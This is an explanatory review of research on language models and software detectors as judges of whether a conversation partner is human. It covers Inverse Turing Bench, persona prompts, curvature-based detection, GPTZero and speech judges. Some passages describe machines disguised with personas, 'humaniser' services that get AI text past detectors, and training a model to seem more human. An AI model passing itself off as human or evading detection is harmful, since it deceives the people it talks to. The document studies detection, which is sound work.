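For Inverse Turing Bench, Hager and colleagues asked each model to pick the human from a pair of transcripts. They told the models that the AI was "highly advanced" and that the differences might be very subtle, although in 61 of the 557 pairs the AI was ELIZA. The models had to return only a letter, without an explanation. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) gave the same pairs to other models and also asked for three to five short statements of evidence for each choice.

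A judge can be much more accurate when it sees witnesses in pairs, because it can compare them. The commercial detector GPTZero correctly classified 77% of the benchmark's witnesses when it judged them one at a time, and 89% of the pairs. A score of 70% on pairs is therefore less impressive than 70% on single witnesses.

Pairs have a drawback too, because a model may favour one position. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave judges two short answers to the same question, one by a person and one by GPT-4. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose whichever answer came first. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency favoured neither the person nor GPT-4. Hager and colleagues used only one order for each pair, but the human comes first in 274 pairs and second in 283, so a model that always chose the first transcript would score 49%.

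GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Zhao and colleagues asked which answer came from a person half of the time, and which came from an AI the other half. The two questions are equivalent, because identifying one answer also identifies the other. Yet GPT-4 was right more than half the time when asked to find the AI, and wrong more than half the time when asked to find the human. It favoured the longer answer in both cases, and that was usually the AI's. Testing with only one wording would therefore have given a misleading picture of GPT-4's ability. In a later round with answers written by GPT-5, GPT-5 as the judge did about equally well with both questions.

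A tester must also choose whether to show the model each transcript in a new session (separate presentation) or many transcripts in one session (serial presentation). In a serial session, the model might detect that several witnesses were given the same prompt, or that it has answered "human" 20 times in a row. But a mistaken assumption early in the session can spoil all the later verdicts, and the result may depend on the order of the transcripts.

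### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges

In the 2024 experiment, Rathi and colleagues gave two OpenAI models transcripts from the public Turing test and asked for single verdicts. GPT-3.5 was 31.4% accurate and GPT-4 36.4%, both much worse than chance. The human readers had scored 48.6% and the live interrogators 64.8%.

GPT-4 judged real humans to be human 34.8% of the time and the best GPT-4 witness to be human 70.9% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 36.4%. If no more than half of the witnesses were people, this means that GPT-4 recognised between 36% and 38% of the machines and called more than 60% of them human. Reversing every verdict would have given an accuracy of 63.6%, almost as high as that of the live interrogators.

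So GPT-4 detected a difference between people and machines but labelled them the wrong way round. It made the same mistake when it had to find the human in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Some human witnesses imitated a machine, which probably made the task harder, but live interrogators still recognised most of the humans.

GPT-4 did better when Rathi and colleagues showed it 50 transcripts in series. It got 29 (58%) right. They compared this with the mistaken figure of 58.2% for the readers' accuracy.

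Fifty verdicts are too few to show that GPT-4 matched or beat anyone. The 95% range around its score runs from about 44% to 71%, which includes chance and the scores of the human readers and the live interrogators. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six. The range excludes the 36.4% that GPT-4 scored with separate presentation, so seeing the transcripts together probably helped, unless these 50 cases happened to be easier. Even this range may be too narrow, because all 50 verdicts came from one session and the same mistake could have affected many of them.

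A year later, GPT-4o scored 49% on transcripts from the undergraduate test, significantly below both the readers (60%) and the live interrogators (64%). It wasn't guessing, though, because it called a larger share of the humans human (92%) than of the machines (75%), which GPT-4 had not done. It scored low mainly because it rarely answered "AI", calling 81% of all witnesses human when almost two thirds were machines. With equal numbers of humans and machines, the same rates would have given it 58.5%.

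GPT-4o correctly identified ELIZA, a crude chatbot, as a machine 84% of the time. But it judged the best GPT-4o witness, which had an informal persona, to be human in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for the human readers. Having the same underlying model as the witness did not help it recognise the witness as a machine.

### The design and results of Inverse Turing Bench

Hasan and colleagues used the same 557 games from Jones and Bergen's paired test as Hager and colleagues. They left out any game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, because they considered short conversations obvious or uninformative. This made little difference to the live score, which was 54.6% for these 557 games and about 53% for all the games.

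The judges received no solved examples. In one published pair, the first witness likes hiking, names a favourite trail and orders a cheeseburger without tomato. The second plays *League* and *Overwatch*, grew up in San Diego and has a favourite taco place there. Both write short messages with few capitals and little punctuation. The judge has to choose which witness is human, and Hager and colleagues don't reveal the answer.

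The table gives their results for selected judges. "Reasoning" is text that some models can generate before they answer, which users can lengthen, shorten or turn off.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy on 557 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | High | 67.7% |
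| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | On | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximum | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | On | 57.5% |
| Live interrogators | – | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | – | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | – | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 44.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 39.9% |

Opus 4.6 picked the human in 434 of the 557 pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 423. With that many pairs, the 95% range extends about four percentage points either side of each score, so the two models are too close to rank. Both scored well above the live interrogators, who picked the human in 304 pairs.

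The old models in the table serve as a control. GPT-4 still scored at chance and GPT-3.5 still well below chance, so the high scores of 2026 reflect better judges, not just easier transcripts or the switch to pairs.

Language models may have overtaken live interrogators before 2026. In tests by Hasan and colleagues on the same 557 pairs, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 64.8%, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 53.7%. Their prompt asked for reasons as well as a verdict, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those in the table, but GPT-5's ten-point lead over the interrogators is too large to be due to chance.

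However, two recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.6, did worse than guessing. Both are much smaller than the leading models. Within a single generation, Opus 4.6 beat the smaller Sonnet 4.6 by about 14 points when neither used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 beat its own "mini" version by 13 points at high effort.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Hager and colleagues ran nine models at more than one reasoning setting. Seven did better at their highest setting than at their lowest and two did worse, with an average gain of only about one point. The four OpenAI models all improved, by between one and five points, while Sonnet 4.6 fell by five. Using a better model made far more difference. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored almost 20 points more than Opus 4.1.

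Thinking longer helps a judge only if the judge interprets the evidence correctly. A model that treats slang as a sign of a human may become more confident in the wrong answer as it finds more slang.

### Judging a machine with a persona

Scores differ greatly between the 271 pairs in which the machine had a persona prompt and the 286 in which it had none, and the averages don't show this. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the number of correct answers in each group.

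| Judge | Without persona | 95% range | With persona | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 93–98% | 59.0% | 53–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 90–96% | 57.6% | 52–63% |
| Live interrogators | 68.5% | 63–74% | 39.9% | 34–46% |

Opus picked the human in 160 of the 271 persona pairs (59%) and GPT-5.5 in 156 (58%). Both did better than guessing, though the lower end of GPT-5.5's range is barely above 50%. The live interrogators picked the human in only 108 pairs (40%), and even the top of their range is below 50%, so they found the machine more convincing than the person.

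The persona lowered the models' accuracy by 36 or 37 points and the interrogators' by 29. Opus still led the interrogators by about 19 points on the persona pairs, with a rough range of 11 to 27.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the 286 pairs without a persona include ELIZA and GPT-4o, which never played with one. Opus and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. But the difference must still come almost entirely from the prompt, because Opus made only 12 mistakes in all 286 pairs. Even if all 12 involved GPT-4.5 or LLaMA, which account for 145 of those pairs, Opus would have been 92% accurate with these two models. When they had a persona, its accuracy fell to 59%.

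Jones and Bergen (2025) describe the instructions without a persona as "very minimal" in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper. The persona prompt added a character, a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, and precise style rules. The model was to keep most replies under five words and never end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe for missing letters. It could use slang such as "fr" and "ngl", but not in every sentence, and it was not to try very hard to seem human. The gamer in the published pair fits this description closely, but so would many students in San Diego.

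Such short replies also leave a judge with less evidence. A dozen four-word replies may contain nothing that a real teenager wouldn't write, whereas sixty messages of advice-column prose would give a judge many chances to notice something. It is unclear how much of the models' failure comes from missing evidence and how much from misreading the evidence that is there. GPTZero did not lose accuracy in this way on the same persona transcripts, which suggests that the transcripts do contain usable evidence.

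All 271 witnesses had essentially the same persona, so the ranges in the table reflect only chance variation in which games people played and leave out the effect of changing the persona. A retired teacher with careful spelling, for example, might be easier or harder to detect. Using one persona also gives an advantage to any judge that has learned that persona.

### When a model sees the clues but misreads them

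Hasan and colleagues found a way to get much better verdicts from weak judges. They collected 2,735 statements of evidence from GPT-5's verdicts, such as claims that a witness kept replies brief or made small typing errors, and condensed them into 32 traits. They then asked a model to rate each witness on every trait from 1 to 5. The model no longer had to decide who was human, because a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that gives each trait a weight, turned the ratings into a verdict.

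Using GPT-5's ratings, the formula classified 77.5% of single witnesses correctly. GPT-5's own verdicts were correct 64.8% of the time, even though it had pairs of witnesses to compare. The gain was larger for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Its own verdicts were correct 40.4% of the time, which is worse than chance, but the formula classified 73.9% of witnesses correctly from its descriptions of them.

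The comparison somewhat favors the formula. It learned its weights from nine tenths of the conversations, labeled with the correct answers, and Hasan and colleagues then tested it on the remaining tenth. The models that judged directly had no answers to learn from. Because the same persona appears throughout the data, the formula could also have learned that persona's writing style.

Some of the weights show where a judge's intuition might fail. Hasan and colleagues selected all the traits as signs of a human, and brief, casual replies and typing errors did point strongly to one. But natural, idiomatic phrasing, slang, playful humour and well-timed questions back to the interrogator pointed towards the machine once the formula had taken the other traits into account. The persona prompt had asked for slang, some dry humour and the occasional question. A judge who counts these as signs of a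 human will be wrong about a machine that follows its instructions well. The weights should be read with some caution, because many of the traits overlap, and a formula can give one trait a negative weight to offset another.

The ratings also helped separate humans from machines in a very different setting. Hasan and colleagues applied a 16-trait version to 146 practice conversations between doctors and cancer patients. A human actor played the patient in half of them, and GPT-3.5 did in the other half. A randomly chosen human patient would outscore a randomly chosen machine about 91% of the time. But the human patients' average score was so low that the original formula would convert it into a 16% chance of being human. The formula could still rank the patients, but anyone using it to judge individual patients would first need to find a new cut-off.

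A good judge can also help train a model to seem more human. Hasan and colleagues used their score to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, then asked 69 people to chat with two models side by side and say which seemed more human. The trained model won 62% of its comparisons and the untrained version 54%. The gain is modest, but the training builds the human style into the model itself, which a persona prompt does not do.

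### What the lead over live interrogators is worth

The best judges in the benchmark are newer than the machines they judged. Hager and colleagues point out that the judges' training data may include output from GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA. The live interrogators had no comparable preparation. Machines from 2026 may be harder for the same judges to recognise.

More worryingly, Opus could have seen the test itself in its training data, because Jones and Bergen had already released the transcripts with the correct answers. But if it had simply memorised the answers, it should have done as well with persona pairs as with the others, and it did worse. Familiarity with how GPT-4.5 and LLaMA normally write explains the pattern better, because it would help most when those models had not been told to write differently.

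Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that a judge doesn't have to be newer than the witness. In their second experiment, GPT-5 judged answers by GPT-5. The test used eight short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that a judge could not identify the machine or the human by looking for the worse answer. They collected 1,920 verdicts from people, who each judged one pair of answers, and 1,920 from the model.

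GPT-5 had a d-prime of about 2.1 when it looked for the AI and 2.0 when it looked for the human, while the people scored 0.8 and 0.3. With so few verdicts on each pair, the method can't produce a value much above 2.5, so GPT-5 was not far from a perfect score. A year earlier, when GPT-4 wrote the answers and also judged them, people did better than GPT-4 on both questions. GPT-5 was much better at recognising the machine's answers than GPT-4 had been, although they had become harder for people to recognise.

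These were short written answers rather than conversations, and nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person, so they are closer to the benchmark's pairs without a persona. The experiment shows that a model can recognise undisguised text from its own generation. It is not yet known whether GPT-5 can manage the harder task of recognising GPT-5 in the role of a quiet gamer. Jones and Bergen's longer paired games, in which GPT-5 was a witness, would be suitable for testing this.

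The interrogators may also set a low standard for what people can do, because they had no training and most made small talk. The models benefited from any useful questions the interrogators asked and could process both transcripts in full, while an interrogator had to hold two conversations within five minutes.

A displaced test on the same pairs would help to separate these advantages. Hager and colleagues' comparison included no human transcript readers, so it cannot show whether people would also improve if they only had to read. Readers in the 2025 experiment did slightly worse than interrogators, which suggests that people wouldn't improve much. But those readers judged single witnesses, and readers might do better with two transcripts to compare at leisure.

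Locke Identity Networks, an identity company, sponsored part of the experiments and may benefit from evidence that people can't recognise bots unaided. There is no sign that it influenced the results, and the live interrogators' poor score comes from Jones and Bergen's earlier experiment. Outsiders can also check the models' scores. The research group's dataset page, roc-hci's *Turing Test Judge Benchmark*, offers the paired dialogues for download and explains how to submit a new judge's answers to a public leaderboard. However, the correct answers are available elsewhere, so a very high score from an unknown entrant would need independent confirmation.

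### Letting the model ask the questions

A model that questioned the witness itself could try the unusual tactics that worked for a few interrogators, instead of relying on Ana's questions about breakfast. If Opus did much better than 59% against persona witnesses when it asked its own questions, the transcripts were limiting its performance. If it did no better, the problem would more likely be its choice of questions or its reading of the answers.

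Nobody appears to have published such a test with the model as sole interrogator, but in one experiment models judged alongside people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats. A program assigned them to rooms of four under false names, without telling them how many humans were present. After three minutes, it asked everyone to name the humans.

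This lets a model judge follow up a suspicious answer, which it can't do with a transcript. But each participant is also being judged, and has to appear human (or at least join in) while trying to expose the others. With four participants and three minutes, there is little time to question any one of them. Di Maio and colleagues report that participants still sometimes mistook models for humans, and that some of the errors were unexpected. Because the experiment involved only 17 people, it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of who judges best.

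Charles, the creator of a game called Find the Human, describes it in *Charles's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. One person joins four AI agents in an anonymous chatroom, they all talk for a few minutes, and then the agents vote on who is human. Anyone can enter their own detection program, and both sides receive chess-style ratings based on their results. The person wins by avoiding detection, so a good player will try to write like a bot. A program that gets good at this game will have learned to catch people pretending to be machines, which may be little help in detecting a machine pretending to be a person.

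## Using statistical detectors and trained classifiers

The commercial detector GPTZero was the most accurate judge on Inverse Turing Bench. It beat the best language model and remained accurate against machines with a persona prompt. DetectGPT, another well-known detector that works very differently, did no better than guessing on the same transcripts.

### Log-likelihood

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by picking tokens with fairly high probabilities. People choose their words for other reasons, so their writing should be less predictable on average.

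Suppose Ana asks two witnesses what they had for breakfast. A detector looks up the probability of each word in a reply, given her question and the words before it. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get the mean log-likelihood. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Probability of each word | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "i had cold pizza" | 20%, 50%, 1%, 10% | −2.3 |
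| "i had scrambled eggs" | 20%, 50%, 5%, 80% | −1.4 |

A score closer to zero means more predictable text. "Cold" is an unlikely word at that point, so it lowers the first reply's score, while "eggs" is almost certain after "scrambled". The detector labels a witness a machine if the score is above a threshold the tester picks. Four words are far too few to judge a witness, so in practice the detector averages over everything the witness wrote.

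Some detectors use perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale. The first reply has a perplexity of 10, which means that its words were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely options. The second reply has a perplexity of 4.

### Curvature

In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed checking how a text's probability score changes when its wording is altered slightly. They expected a language model's text to lie near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change would make it less probable. People don't write to maximise probability, so a small change to their wording could raise or lower the score.

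*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which introduced a quicker version of the method, describes the original procedure as three steps: perturb, score and compare. A second language model first blanks out a few words and fills the gaps with alternatives. The detector then calculates the log-likelihood of the original and of each altered version. Finally, it takes the difference:

curvature = log-likelihood of the original − average log-likelihood of the altered versions

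The next table applies this to the two breakfast replies, using total rather than mean log-likelihoods. The scores of the altered versions are again invented.

| Reply | Original | Three altered versions | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i had cold pizza" | −9.2 | −8.7, −9.9, −9.0 | 0.0 |
| "i had scrambled eggs" | −5.5 | −7.3, −8.9, −6.6 | 2.1 |

Two changes to the first reply make it more probable and one makes it less probable, so the average probability stays the same. Every change to the second reply makes it less probable, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

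The name comes from geometry. On the graph of a function f, the difference between the height at a point x and the average height a small step h to either side is f(x) − ½[f(x + h) + f(x − h)]. This is approximately −½h²f″(x), where the second derivative f″ measures how the graph bends. The difference is positive at a peak and zero on a straight slope. Text can vary in many directions, and Mitchell and colleagues show that their measure approximates the total bend across all of them.

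They tested it on news articles, making 100 altered versions of each with about 15% of the words masked. When the machine articles were written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen machine article scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier measure.

The conditions were favourable, because the model that wrote the articles also scored them. A tester with a chat transcript usually doesn't know which model wrote it, and may be unable to get word probabilities from that model, so another model has to do the scoring. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) compared scoring models on text from 15 generators and found that OPT-125M, a very small model, worked best overall. When a much larger model from the same family did the scoring, machine text often had a curvature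 no higher than human text. The small model gives high scores to a wider range of machine text, including text from models unlike itself.

### Results on the 2024 transcripts

In 2024, Rathi and colleagues tried both measures on the 500 transcripts they had given to students and to GPT-4. They used OPT-125M to score the witness's words based on everything said up to that point. To measure curvature, they made five versions of each witness message, each with at least one change.

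Log-likelihood classified 62% of the transcripts correctly and curvature 69%. The live interrogators had managed 65%.

Log-likelihood correctly classified only 47% of transcripts from the best GPT-4 witness, because that witness was about as predictable as the humans. The prompt that made it convincing to people also made it hard to detect with this method. Curvature did better because every type of machine witness, including this one, scored higher on average than the humans. But individual witnesses varied so much that many humans and machines had similar scores.

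These accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because Rathi and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same 500 transcripts, half with human witnesses and half with machines. Even a worthless measure would average about 53% at its best threshold on these transcripts, because some threshold would fit the sample by chance. The effect is usually smaller for a measure that works, so it can't explain a score of 69%. But it weakens the comparison with the live interrogators, who were only four points less accurate than curvature. A gap that small could be due to chance even without a fitted threshold. A fairer test would have set the threshold on some of the transcripts and measured accuracy on the rest.

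The threshold for curvature was also odd, at −0.88. If Rathi and colleagues subtracted in the same order as Mitchell and colleagues, a negative value means the altered messages were more probable than the originals. This makes sense in casual chat, because the gap-filling program may replace "lol" or a misspelt word with something more ordinary. The measure would then partly reflect how unconventional the witness's writing was, which a persona prompt can easily change.

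### Detectors on Inverse Turing Bench

Hager and colleagues tested two existing detectors on the 557 pairs in their benchmark. They also trained two classifiers to check whether the transcripts contained patterns that a simple program could learn.

| Detector | Text used | Trained on other pairs from the benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Witness's turns | No | 89.4% |
| GPTZero | Whole dialogue | No | 86.2% |
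| DistilBERT | Whole dialogue | Yes | 78.5% |
| Word frequencies | Witness's turns | Yes | 47.0% |
| DetectGPT | Not specified | No | 46.3% |

GPTZero gives each text a probability of being human, and Hager and colleagues took the dialogue with the higher probability as the human one. GPTZero's lead of more than 11 points over Opus is too large to be due to chance. It did slightly worse when given the whole dialogue, probably because the interrogator's text, which is human in both conversations, blurs the difference between the witnesses.

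DistilBERT is a small language model that researchers can train to sort texts into categories. Hager and colleagues divided the pairs into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. It matched Opus, a far larger model. However, it had trained on hundreds of games with the same machines and persona as the test games. Each participant in the live experiment had also been a witness four times, so unless the researchers kept each person's games together, the training data could have included other games by witnesses in the test set. DistilBERT's score shows that the transcripts contain patterns a program can learn, but it doesn't show how well the program would do against a new machine.

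The classifier based on word frequencies had the same opportunity to learn and still scored at chance. This is surprising, since ELIZA relies on stock phrases and the persona prompt recommends particular slang. The set-up may explain the result. If the classifier received both witnesses' words as a single text, its input didn't show which witness used which word. Hager and colleagues conclude that word frequency alone doesn't capture the patterns, but the comparison with DistilBERT is inexact because DistilBERT also received the interrogator's turns.

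### Why curvature worked in 2024 and failed in 2026

DetectGPT measures curvature. Hager and colleagues ran it using OPT-125M to score the text, as Rathi and colleagues had done. DetectGPT picked the human in 258 of 557 pairs, which is slightly below half and consistent with guessing.

The lack of a fitted threshold can't be the main reason, because a detector comparing two dialogues doesn't need one. It only has to identify which dialogue has the higher curvature. Having both witnesses to compare should have made the task easier.

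The machines had changed, though. The 2024 transcripts included GPT-3.5 and many GPT-4 witnesses that interrogators easily identified as machines. In 2026, almost half of the pairs included GPT-4.5 or LLaMA with a persona that kept most replies under five words. DetectGPT was designed for paragraphs. Changing one word of a four-word message can move its score a long way in either direction, whether a person or a model wrote it.

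Newer models may also produce text to which an older scoring model doesn't assign especially high probability. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, tested Fast-DetectGPT and a related detector, Binoculars, on text by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other recent models. With each detector set to mislabel 1% of human texts as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT caught 33% of machine-written essays but only 0.1% of machine-written product reviews. Human reviews tended to score as more machine-like than the machine-written ones. Adam and colleagues blame the older language models the detectors use for scoring. They work for a competitor, but the result fits what happened to DetectGPT on the benchmark.

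Differences in method could also matter. Rathi and colleagues altered each witness message separately. Hager and colleagues describe altering each dialogue, and don't say whether they removed the interrogator's turns or adjusted for length. Because the score can fall further for a longer text, a detector without a length adjustment would tend to choose the longer dialogue as the machine's, and would be wrong whenever a person wrote more than a machine with a terse persona.

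Running the 2024 procedure unchanged on the 2026 transcripts would show how much of the failure comes from the machines and how much from the method. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that using probabilities alone can be suboptimal, and they add a component that learns from data.

### What kind of detector GPTZero is

Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as "token-probability-based", the same category as DetectGPT, and conclude that such detectors resist persona prompts better than language models do. But Adam and colleagues, who all worked at GPTZero when they did the research, describe it as a deep-learning classifier trained on millions of texts labeled by source.

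The confusion probably comes from how GPTZero first worked. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes GPTZero as measuring perplexity with a version of the older model GPT-2, along with "burstiness", or how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence. It treated low variation as a sign of machine-written text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) still describes GPTZero in these terms, although it classes it as a trained detector.

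DetectGPT, the one detector in the table that clearly relies on word probabilities, failed. GPTZero's success is evidence that training on a very large collection of human and machine text works.

GPTZero's current program sorts texts into human, AI and mixed, with subcategories for AI text that another program has paraphrased and human text that an AI has polished. It also rates every sentence. Training adjusts the program to reduce errors on whole documents and single sentences at the same time. A final step changes many uncertain verdicts of "AI" or "mixed" to "human", because a false accusation can seriously harm a writer. This step may be one reason GPTZero did worse on single witnesses than on pairs, where only the order of the two scores matters.

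The training data listed by Adam and colleagues includes about 28 million documents, mostly news and web articles, and only 32,000 conversations, all labeled "AI". A program trained this way might learn to treat chat itself as a sign of a machine. The paired test wouldn't reveal this problem, since both texts are chats, but the program could mistake people for machines when it judges one person at a time. Hager and colleagues don't say how many of GPTZero's errors on single witnesses were of this kind.

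### Persona prompts and ELIZA

GPTZero picked the human in 36 of the 61 pairs with ELIZA (59%), which is too few to rule out guessing. It must therefore have been right in 462 of the other 496 pairs (93%), which involved modern models. Even if all 34 mistakes in those pairs were on models with a persona, GPTZero was right in 237 of the 271 persona pairs (87%), compared with 59% for Opus.

This is the strongest result so far for an automated judge against a disguised machine. It has several possible explanations, but outsiders can't easily choose between them because GPTZero's design is secret.

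A persona prompt controls only some of a model's habits. A language model acting as judge may accept the slang and missing apostrophes as signs of a person. A trained classifier instead gives weight to whatever features separated humans from models in its training data, which may include slight preferences in wording that the prompt didn't mention. In the formula that Hasan and colleagues trained, for example, slang made a witness more likely to be classed as a machine.

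Adam and colleagues also trained GPTZero on disguised text. They asked language models to reword their own output and translated some of it through as many as four other languages. They used paraphrasing programs and commercial "humanisers", services that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. They also searched for word substitutions that would fool GPTZero, and trained it on the results. To recognise AI text after these changes, a classifier can't depend much on punctuation or a few words that language models overuse.

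GPTZero regularly collects public datasets, so the benchmark's transcripts could have been in its training data. But a program that had memorised these games should have recognised ELIZA too. The listed training data also include no human conversations, although the published games contain hundreds.

ELIZA's replies are made of stock phrases and the interrogator's own words, so very little in them resembles the output of a language model, which helps explain its success. Hager and colleagues call GPTZero "more of an LLM detector than an AI detector", and Adam and colleagues admit that it can generalise poorly to weaker models such as GPT-2. By contrast, the 2024 log-likelihood test was stronger on ELIZA, because ELIZA's replies tended to be more predictable than the humans'.

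A simple scripted bot could therefore get past GPTZero even though most people would notice it. A language model such as Opus, which never missed ELIZA, could catch such bots, and Hager and colleagues suggest testing a combination of the two. On these transcripts, sending just the ELIZA pairs to Opus would have raised GPTZero's score to 94%, but a real system would need a way to identify which conversations to send.

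### How far to trust GPTZero's own tests

Adam and colleagues report even better results than the benchmark. They tested GPTZero on five kinds of text, none of them conversation, with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine examples of each. It identified between 97% and 99.7% of the machine texts and mislabeled fewer than 1% of the human ones. An appendix also describes smaller test sets with much older models, so it is hard to tell which texts produced which results.

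Adam and colleagues also tested GPTZero on 1,000 AI texts disguised by paraphrasing methods and nine humanising services. It detected 93.5% of them, while two commercial rivals, Originality and Pangram, detected 57.3% and 49.7%. However, the researchers had trained GPTZero on samples from the same services, so text from a new service might evade it more often. Because the set contained no human texts, the test did not measure how often the detectors mislabel human writing as AI.

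Independent tests are a better guide, but they soon go out of date. In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), GPTZero correctly classified 98.1% of human-written academic abstracts but only 24.3% of those written by ChatGPT. Its accuracy on the ChatGPT abstracts fell from 42.5% to 8.1% as ChatGPT was given more information. GPTZero's current detector is a different program. In *AI Detection*, on its website, the company says that researchers often treat detectors as if they never changed, and that they should state which version they used. Hager and colleagues don't give a version number, which will make their result harder to repeat.

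For chat, their benchmark is the best independent evidence, and its persona pairs also test disguise. But it doesn't show how well GPTZero would perform on a different persona, a single ten-word comment, or messages passed through a humanising service before reaching the interrogator.

### Judging recorded speech

A voice gives a judge evidence that a transcript leaves out. *Human or Machine?* reports a displaced and an inverted test on recordings of nine speech-to-speech systems, which take spoken input and reply in speech. The systems included voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

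Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. In some, the system was told to play a role, such as a taxi driver or the speaker's mother, and sometimes also to sound human. The researchers discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and evened out the pauses and volume. For comparison, they collected conversations between two people. They also made 144 artificial conversations by having text-to-speech programs read scripts in copies of the volunteers' voices.

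In an online game, 397 people then listened and decided whether the second speaker was human. The results below also include AI models that can process sound, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Two people | Speech-to-speech system | Scripted synthetic voices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 70.3% | 83.6% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 72.9% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Average of nine models | 62.4% | 40.1% | 31.3% | 45.3% |
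| Specially trained judge | 95.1% | 97.2% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

Listeners judged the speech-to-speech systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, so people find these systems much easier to recognise than a persona in text. The systems remembered what had been said and stayed logical almost as well as humans do. Listeners could recognise them by their flat rhythm and emotion, and by their habit of agreeing and apologising too much. Most of these clues are missing from a transcript.

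The nine models look worse than chance partly because two thirds of the test recordings were machines. Always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, more than Gemini, the best of the nine. Most of the others tended to answer "human". GPT-4o's audio model recognised 96% of the human speakers but only one of the 144 scripted synthetic conversations. With equal numbers of humans and machines, the nine would have averaged about 49%. They may also have done worse because they were instructed to decide from the sound of the voice whether it was AI-generated, with no mention of the excessive agreement or the formal language.

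The study can't show whether a machine judges better than a live interrogator, because the volunteers who spoke to the systems knew what they were talking to and gave no verdicts. The listeners had the same role as transcript readers, except that they heard the conversation.

### A judge trained on 18 ratings

To build a better judge, the researchers started with Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that can process sound. Training it directly to answer "human" or "machine" raised its score from 41.6% to only 57.4%, and it still missed 90% of the scripted synthetic voices.

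They did better when they split the task in two, much as Hasan and colleagues did with text. The judge first rates the second speaker on 18 features, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). These include rhythm, breathing sounds, filler words such as "um", vague expressions, and excessive agreement. A simple formula then turns the ratings into a verdict. Someone who doubts the verdict can check which features produced it.

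The ratings are ordered, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 is a smaller error than mistaking it for a 1. To account for this, the judge converts the recording into a single number, z, for each feature. Four cut-points divide the number line into five regions, one for each rating. The probability that the rating is i or lower is σ(Cᵢ − z), where Cᵢ is the cut-point above region i and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If z for rhythm is far above the highest cut-point, the probability of a rating of 4 or lower is close to zero, so a 5 is nearly certain. The final formula uses z rather than the rating, which preserves differences between two speakers who would both get a 5. Replacing this scale with a standard layer that ignored the order lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.3%.

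The judge learned the ratings from people. Graduate students listened to the training conversations without knowing who was human and scored all 18 features. Three experts, who did know, then revised 29% of the scores, by about two points on average. With the students' original scores, the judge was 87.9% accurate. The revisions make the ratings a less reliable guide to what listeners hear, because an expert who knows that a speaker is a machine may find the rhythm more mechanical. They didn't reveal the answers for the test recordings.

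The 96.1% is also the best result from 120,000 combinations of settings. Before this tuning, the judge averaged 91.1% over five runs. The researchers don't make clear which recordings they used to choose the best combination. If these included the test set, the final score is too high for the same reason as the 2024 thresholds. The untuned average is still far above the listeners' 72.8%.

### Does the speech judge generalise?

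The main test measures performance on familiar machines, because the same nine systems appear in the training and test recordings. The scripted synthetic voices were new to the judge, but the researchers had copied them from people in the human–machine recordings and added background noise from the same source. Many of the human conversations came from older collections made elsewhere. A judge that had learned to recognise the studio could therefore have classified some synthetic recordings correctly without noticing anything artificial about the speech.

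Three tests on outside recordings, each with 64 conversations, address part of this concern. The judge correctly classified 63 of the 64 conversations made with another speech synthesiser, CosyVoice2. It also correctly classified the speakers as human in 63 noisy telephone calls and in 61 clean recordings from a third collection. Its ratings of individual features matched the experts' exact scores about 65% of the time, only slightly below the 71% on the original data.

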